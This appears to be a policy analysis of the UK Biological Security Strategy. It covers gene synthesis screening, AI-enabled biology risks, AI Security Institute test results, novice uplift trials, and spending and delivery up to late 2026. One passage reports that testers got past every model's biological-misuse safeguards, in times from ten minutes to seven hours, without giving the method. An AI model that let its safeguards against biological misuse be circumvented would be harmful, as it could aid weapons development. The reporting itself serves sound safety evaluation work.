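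The burden on small firms is the most practical objection. A large manufacturer can spread the cost of software and trained reviewers over many more orders than a start-up can. Large companies may welcome rules that their smaller rivals struggle to meet. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists this kind of regulatory capture among the challenges for American policy. AEI expects newer software, some of it based on AI, to reduce the need for human review, which would help small firms. Some companies told RAND Europe that checking a customer costs them about $20. RAND Europe recommends phasing in any requirement and keeping paperwork light for small and medium-sized firms.

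Foreign suppliers are a harder problem. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, point out that many suppliers, particularly in low- and middle-income countries, have no explicit duty to screen. If Parliament regulated only British suppliers, some customers and some of the risk might move abroad. Parliament could limit this by also requiring British laboratories to order only from suppliers that screen, wherever they are.

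The UK could require some screening without a new law. UKRI, the research funder, could make screening a condition of its grants, much like RAND Europe's conditional option. This condition would not cover privately funded companies, including most of the start-ups that ministers want to attract.

Neither approach would stop every determined and well-resourced attacker. RAND Europe assumes that some will try suppliers outside the EU, and most of the benefit in its model comes from deterring opportunists and forcing everyone else to make more attempts. This evidence makes a fairly strong case for compulsory basic checks, mainly because a voluntary scheme is likely to miss the suppliers that matter most. A survey showing near-universal screening would considerably weaken that case.

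### The United States and the European Union

The US has chosen to regulate buyers. Under a policy the White House issued on 5 November 2026, anyone with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers (NTI, *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*). The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Suppliers must screen orders of 50 nucleotides or more, the same threshold as in Britain, using software that a federal agency has verified, and keep records for eight years. Benchtop machines must refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorised. Violators can lose their funding. Privately funded buyers are exempt, but bills to cover the whole market are before Congress. The EU's proposed Biotech Act would make screening mandatory in all member states. British officials have discussed screening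 with their EU counterparts, and suppliers that sell in either market may end up following that market's rules regardless of what Parliament does. Hopkins expects American market-access requirements to have this effect around the world.

### The decision on a statutory footing

In its July 2025 implementation report, the UK Government said it aimed to put the guidance on a statutory footing in the next 12 months, "if deemed necessary and appropriate". This would legally require suppliers to comply. The Government did not say what would make legislation necessary.

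A year later the government had made no decision, but its wording was firmer. It now aimed to "determine" within another 12 months, by July 2027, whether the screening guidance should become statutory. It also planned to scope options for legislation on the strategy's wider recommendations, including on AI-enabled biology, "as soon as parliamentary time allows". This is close to what the two research centres had asked for three years earlier, in June 2023, but it does not commit the government to making the guidance statutory.

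Press reports in August, after the change of prime minister, suggested that the new ministers were leaning towards a law. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026), published on 13 August, cites people familiar with the plans as saying that ministers were considering new biological weapons legislation. Although the headline is about AI, the press has given the most detail about a measure on DNA orders. *Britain perketat kawalan AI elak senjata biologi* (2026), in Singapore's Berita Harian, reported that laboratories might have to screen customers and their orders for synthetic genetic material.

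News18a, a smaller outlet, added that laboratories would have to report suspicious activity. It said ministers were also considering whether to intervene in partnerships between AI companies and universities, some of which hold large amounts of genomic data, and noted that British rules would have limited effect unless other countries with large gene synthesis industries adopted similar ones. A government spokesperson stressed the technology's value for healthcare, food and clean energy, and said that national security came first. By early December 2026 ministers had not announced a decision, and British suppliers could still legally choose not to screen their orders.

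## Progress reported from 2024 to 2026, on AI and overall

The government has published three main accounts of progress on the strategy: a written statement to Parliament on 24 October 2024, and implementation reports on 8 July 2025 and 14 July 2026. AI is more prominent in each account than in the one before. Most of the work they describe is still ordinary public health and emergency planning, where results are easier to check than in the AI work.

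### AI in the three accounts

McFadden's (2024) statement listed nine achievements. Only one was about AI: new standing capabilities for "sensitive testing of biological risks in AI models".

In 2025 the UK Government described this as a standing ability to evaluate how advanced AI could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. It added that officials had worked with AI companies to address the risks and help them develop their own thresholds, the levels of ability at which a company treats a model as more dangerous. It described the danger cautiously, writing that AI tools and engineering biology "have the potential to introduce new risks of misuse".

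By 2026 the UK Government was using firmer wording, writing that the advances now speeding up medical research also give hostile actors new opportunities to pursue biological weapons. In his foreword, Darren Jones named defences against AI-assisted biological threats as a particular focus. Officials had also presented a paper on AI risks to the Australia Group, whose member countries coordinate their export controls on chemical and biological materials.

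### The AI Security Institute

The standing capability is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. It began work as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit. The government renamed it in February 2025.

The strategy does not promise to create a body like AISI. AISI also tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks or evade human control, and it would probably exist without the strategy. Its biological testing does serve Outcome 5, so officials could reasonably report it there. But that testing is better evidence of what the government's AI policy achieved than of what the strategy achieved.

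The AI Security Institute isn't a regulator and can't stop a company from releasing a model. Its chemical and biological team shares its findings with AI companies, British officials and allied governments. The team has also begun to test whether general AI agents could recreate specialised biological tools whose developers have withheld some details, according to the institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026).

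### What AISI's biology tests found

For two years, the AI Security Institute (AISI) shared most of its results on biology only within government and with AI companies. In December 2025 it published an overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on tests of more than 30 models released up to October 2025.

AISI compared the models with people who had PhDs or similar professional experience:

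| Test | Experts' score | Best AI models |
|---|---|---|
| More than 280 open-ended biology questions | 38% | About 61% |
| Solving problems that come up in biology experiments | 44% | A little over 80% |
| Solving such problems from photographs (three tasks) | 42%, 48% and 64% | Above the experts for the first time in mid-2025 |

The questions were private, so developers could not easily train their models on them. However, AI systems marked the troubleshooting answers, and AISI acknowledges that it needs to validate this kind of marking further.

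In a separate study of how much AI helps a person, AISI asked non-experts to write laboratory instructions for an experiment with a virus. Those who used AI had 4.7 times higher odds of producing a feasible set than those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so if a fifth of the internet group had succeeded, for example, just over half of the AI group would have.

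AISI also tested the safeguards meant to stop models from answering dangerous questions, and found a way around them in every system it tried. Some companies had made their safeguards against biological misuse much harder to defeat. An expert needed ten minutes to get past those of one model, and more than seven hours to get past those of another released six months later. Because the UK relies on companies' voluntary measures, the progress by companies that make the effort is encouraging, though AISI found that other companies' safeguards were still easy to defeat.

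### A trial with novices

Good answers from an AI model don't necessarily make someone competent in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly in the United States with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience.

Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus. The researchers randomly split them into a group that could use the internet and a group that could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

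Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group tended to get further, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

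So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because the internet group succeeded so rarely, they calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

AI made a much bigger difference when the work was done entirely on a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and that they beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. This fits AISI's result on written instructions. Together, the two results suggest that the obstacle for novices may be a lack of practical skill.

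That is only partly right. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one of the core tasks. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials for it, 31 tried a plan that could not have worked, often because of bad advice from the models. Of the 29 whose plan was sound, 12 (41%) succeeded. The 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

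The trial is therefore fair evidence that AI gave novices limited help in mid-2025, but weak evidence about the models available by December 2026. AISI's public figures are also becoming outdated. In July 2026 the government promised a second edition of the Trends Report within 12 months, but AISI does not appear to have published it by early December.

### What the government did and planned on AI in 2026

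In its 2026 report, the UK Government conceded that technology was "evolving more rapidly than traditional policy frameworks can adapt" and that this was creating gaps in oversight, regulation and preparedness. The steps it then described were fairly modest.

The first was guidance on genomic data. In 2023 ministers had promised a programme to reduce the risks from biodata. When an MP asked about genomics and China in October 2024, Clark (2024), answering for DSIT in *Genomics*, pointed to work under the strategy. By July 2026 the government had published guidance to help major British holders of genomic data protect it. The government planned to review how well the guidance worked and decide within a year whether to make it compulsory, the same route it has taken with DNA screening. The guidance is meant for organisations that hold the data, so it could limit what some developers of biological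 AI models can build, but only indirectly.

AI is now also used in disease surveillance, a part of the strategy that did not mention AI in 2023. The UK Health Security Agency uses AI-enabled biological tools (models built for biological work) to study drug resistance in tuberculosis and to predict which strains of bird flu might spread to people. Food safety researchers are developing machine learning models that trace the source of *E. coli*. Defence scientists have paid universities and companies to develop AI that can recognise engineered organisms, and will test new analytical tools over the coming year. The government admitted that it had been "too often risk-averse" about using new technology, and said it would make more use of advanced AI models in surveillance. It published no accuracy figures for any of these tools.

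The government also announced £115 million for defences against threats from AI. Only part of the money is for using AI to improve biological security, because it also covers the risks from autonomous AI agents.

The plan to "scope options to legislate" against the dual-use risks of AI-enabled biology could have the greatest consequences, but it is also the least definite. Ministers have not said whether a law would apply to people who develop AI models, use them or supply the data. Any such law would go beyond the 2023 strategy.

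### Delivery beyond AI

In other areas, the government made promises in July 2025 that outsiders can compare with what it reported a year later:

| Promise, July 2025 | Result reported, July 2026 | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Biothreats Radar: full operation across the four nations of the UK | 14 departments and agencies use it | More automated detection, by July 2027 |
| Exercise Pegasus: a national pandemic exercise in autumn 2025 | Done | Published findings, in winter 2026 |
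| Hospital metagenomics: expand from 10 to up to 30 NHS trusts | 18 NHS sites | 30 sites, by July 2027 |
| Microbial forensics: a formal standard procedure | Draft guidance | A first working service, in 2027 |
| Weybridge laboratory (animal disease): transform the site | Main contractor appointed and work begun on interim buildings | Progress towards main construction, by July 2027 |
| Harlow laboratory (public health): choose main suppliers and clear the site | Business case awaiting final approval | Start choosing a main contractor, by July 2027 |

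Exercise Pegasus, the first national pandemic exercise since 2016 and the largest in British history, is the clearest success. Thousands of people took part, from paramedics and other first responders to ministers. The designers invented a virus from a fictional island and kept most of the details secret so that participants had to react as they would in a real crisis. Whether the exercise improves the country's preparedness depends on what officials change afterwards, and they had not yet published the findings when the July report came out.

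Metagenomics means reading all the genetic material in a sample, instead of testing for one suspected germ. It can detect infections that doctors didn't think to look for, including new or engineered ones. In the hospital programme, patients with severe respiratory illness got a diagnosis in seven hours on average, compared with two to three days for standard tests. This is one of the few measured benefits the government reported. The expansion fell short of what was promised, but it is unclear by how much, because the promise was given in trusts and the result in sites, and one trust can run several hospitals.

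The laboratories are the slowest part. The UK Government reported that it had "remobilised" the Harlow programme and rechecked its costs, which suggests that work had stalled. In 2025 it expected to choose the main suppliers within a year, but in 2026 it said that process would start in the following year. It also announced a new laboratory at Porton Down, the defence research site. The Biothreats Radar is working, but the government did not say whether the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments use it, as the promise implied they would.

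### The money

The government did not say in either implementation report whether the £1.5 billion a year it had advertised at the strategy's launch was new money, and it did not repeat the figure. In 2026 it listed other sums:

- £1.83 billion for the three laboratories: £1 billion for Weybridge, £580 million for Porton Down and £250 million over this Parliament for the public health site (which the summary places at Harwell by mistake)
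- around £1 billion for health protection, to support a new pandemic preparedness strategy that the government published in March 2026
- over £2 billion for a plan for the life sciences sector, most of which is not about security
- £606 million a year for health research infrastructure
- £15 million to develop and test new biosecurity technology

These sums can't simply be added up, because they cover different periods and some pay for things the government would have funded anyway. Both reports also include the money for Weybridge. Both list £15 million from the same security fund, and it is unclear whether this is one payment or two.

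By July 2025 officials had completed a detailed assessment of all biosecurity spending and analysed priorities up to 2030, but the UK Government included no results from either in its report. A yearly total from 2022 onwards would show whether spending rose after the strategy. Without one, the laboratories are the best evidence of new investment, and most of that money will pay for buildings that do not yet exist.

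### Is the strategy on track?

In July 2026 the UK Government claimed progress on all 15 outcomes and said it was "on track" to meet every medium-term commitment by 2028. Outsiders can't properly test these claims.

The departments that do the work also supply the information on its progress, and the Cabinet Office, which leads on four outcomes, writes the report. Officials have built a monitoring framework that measures progress on each pillar and outcome numerically, but the government describes it as internal and included no scores in either report. In 2025 the government promised to update the framework every year. In 2026 it described regular reporting into a central database but didn't say whether it had made the update. Some work is also secret for national security reasons, which is legitimate, especially for biological weapons, but doesn't explain why the public can't see scores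 for plant health or hospital testing.

The government can also choose how to describe its past promises. In 2025 it said that over the next year it would develop policy on biodata, the convergence of engineering biology with emerging technologies such as AI, and a culture of safe innovation. When it restated this promise in its 2026 report, it mentioned only biodata and the DNA screening guidance, omitting the commitment closest to AI. Readers would notice the omission only by comparing the two reports.

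What counts as a milestone can also vary. McFadden counted a prototype Biothreats Radar among the achievements of October 2024, but officials first released a version to users across government in May 2025. He may have meant an early version that only its developers had seen.

The claim could still be true. The government openly reported the shortfall in hospital metagenomics, and it has delivered several things that are hard to fake, such as a national exercise and a surveillance tool that officials used in a real outbreak. "On track" is probably about right for the surveillance work and optimistic for the laboratories, but it means very little for Outcome 5, which has no targets.

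Outside reviews have been fairly favourable. King's College London's *Two years on, Britain's Biological Security Strategy makes strides* welcomed the 2025 report and called it candid about where the risks are heading, but argued that the real test would be whether investment and "an integrated operational doctrine" matched the ambition. Officials now have the kind of measurements that the two research centres asked for in 2023, but have only half met that request because they keep the measurements internal.

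### The Burnham government

Keir Starmer's government fell within a week of the second report, and its successor has moved quickly on AI and biology. Louise Haigh, the new lead minister, is also First Secretary of State, which makes her the most senior minister in the cabinet, Civil Service World reported. That should give her more influence with other departments than her predecessor had. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, took over science and innovation, according to the American broadcaster PBS, and presumably Outcome 5 with them.

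On 13 October 2026, Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, the domestic security service, warned in his annual speech on threats that AI could change the danger from biological weapons, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

Eleven days later the government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to help the country withstand biological threats. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) puts its backing at "up to £300mn", including both public money and commitments from companies. EconoTimes' *UK Sets £165 Million AI Biosecurity Plan Ahead of Budget* (2026) reports that a wider set of AI spending plans, published at the same time, gave £165 million to a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, the largest single programme named. Even allowing for the companies' share, these sums are large compared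 with the £115 million that the previous government announced for AI threats of all kinds.

OpenAI and Anthropic are helping to fund the laboratory, according to Tech.eu's *UK government launches AI Biosecurity Lab to tackle emerging biological threats* (2026). Both build models that might make biological misuse easier, so they can reasonably be asked to help pay for the defences. But AISI also tests their models, and a law on AI-enabled biology might regulate them. Ministers who depend on their money for a flagship laboratory may find it harder to be strict with them.
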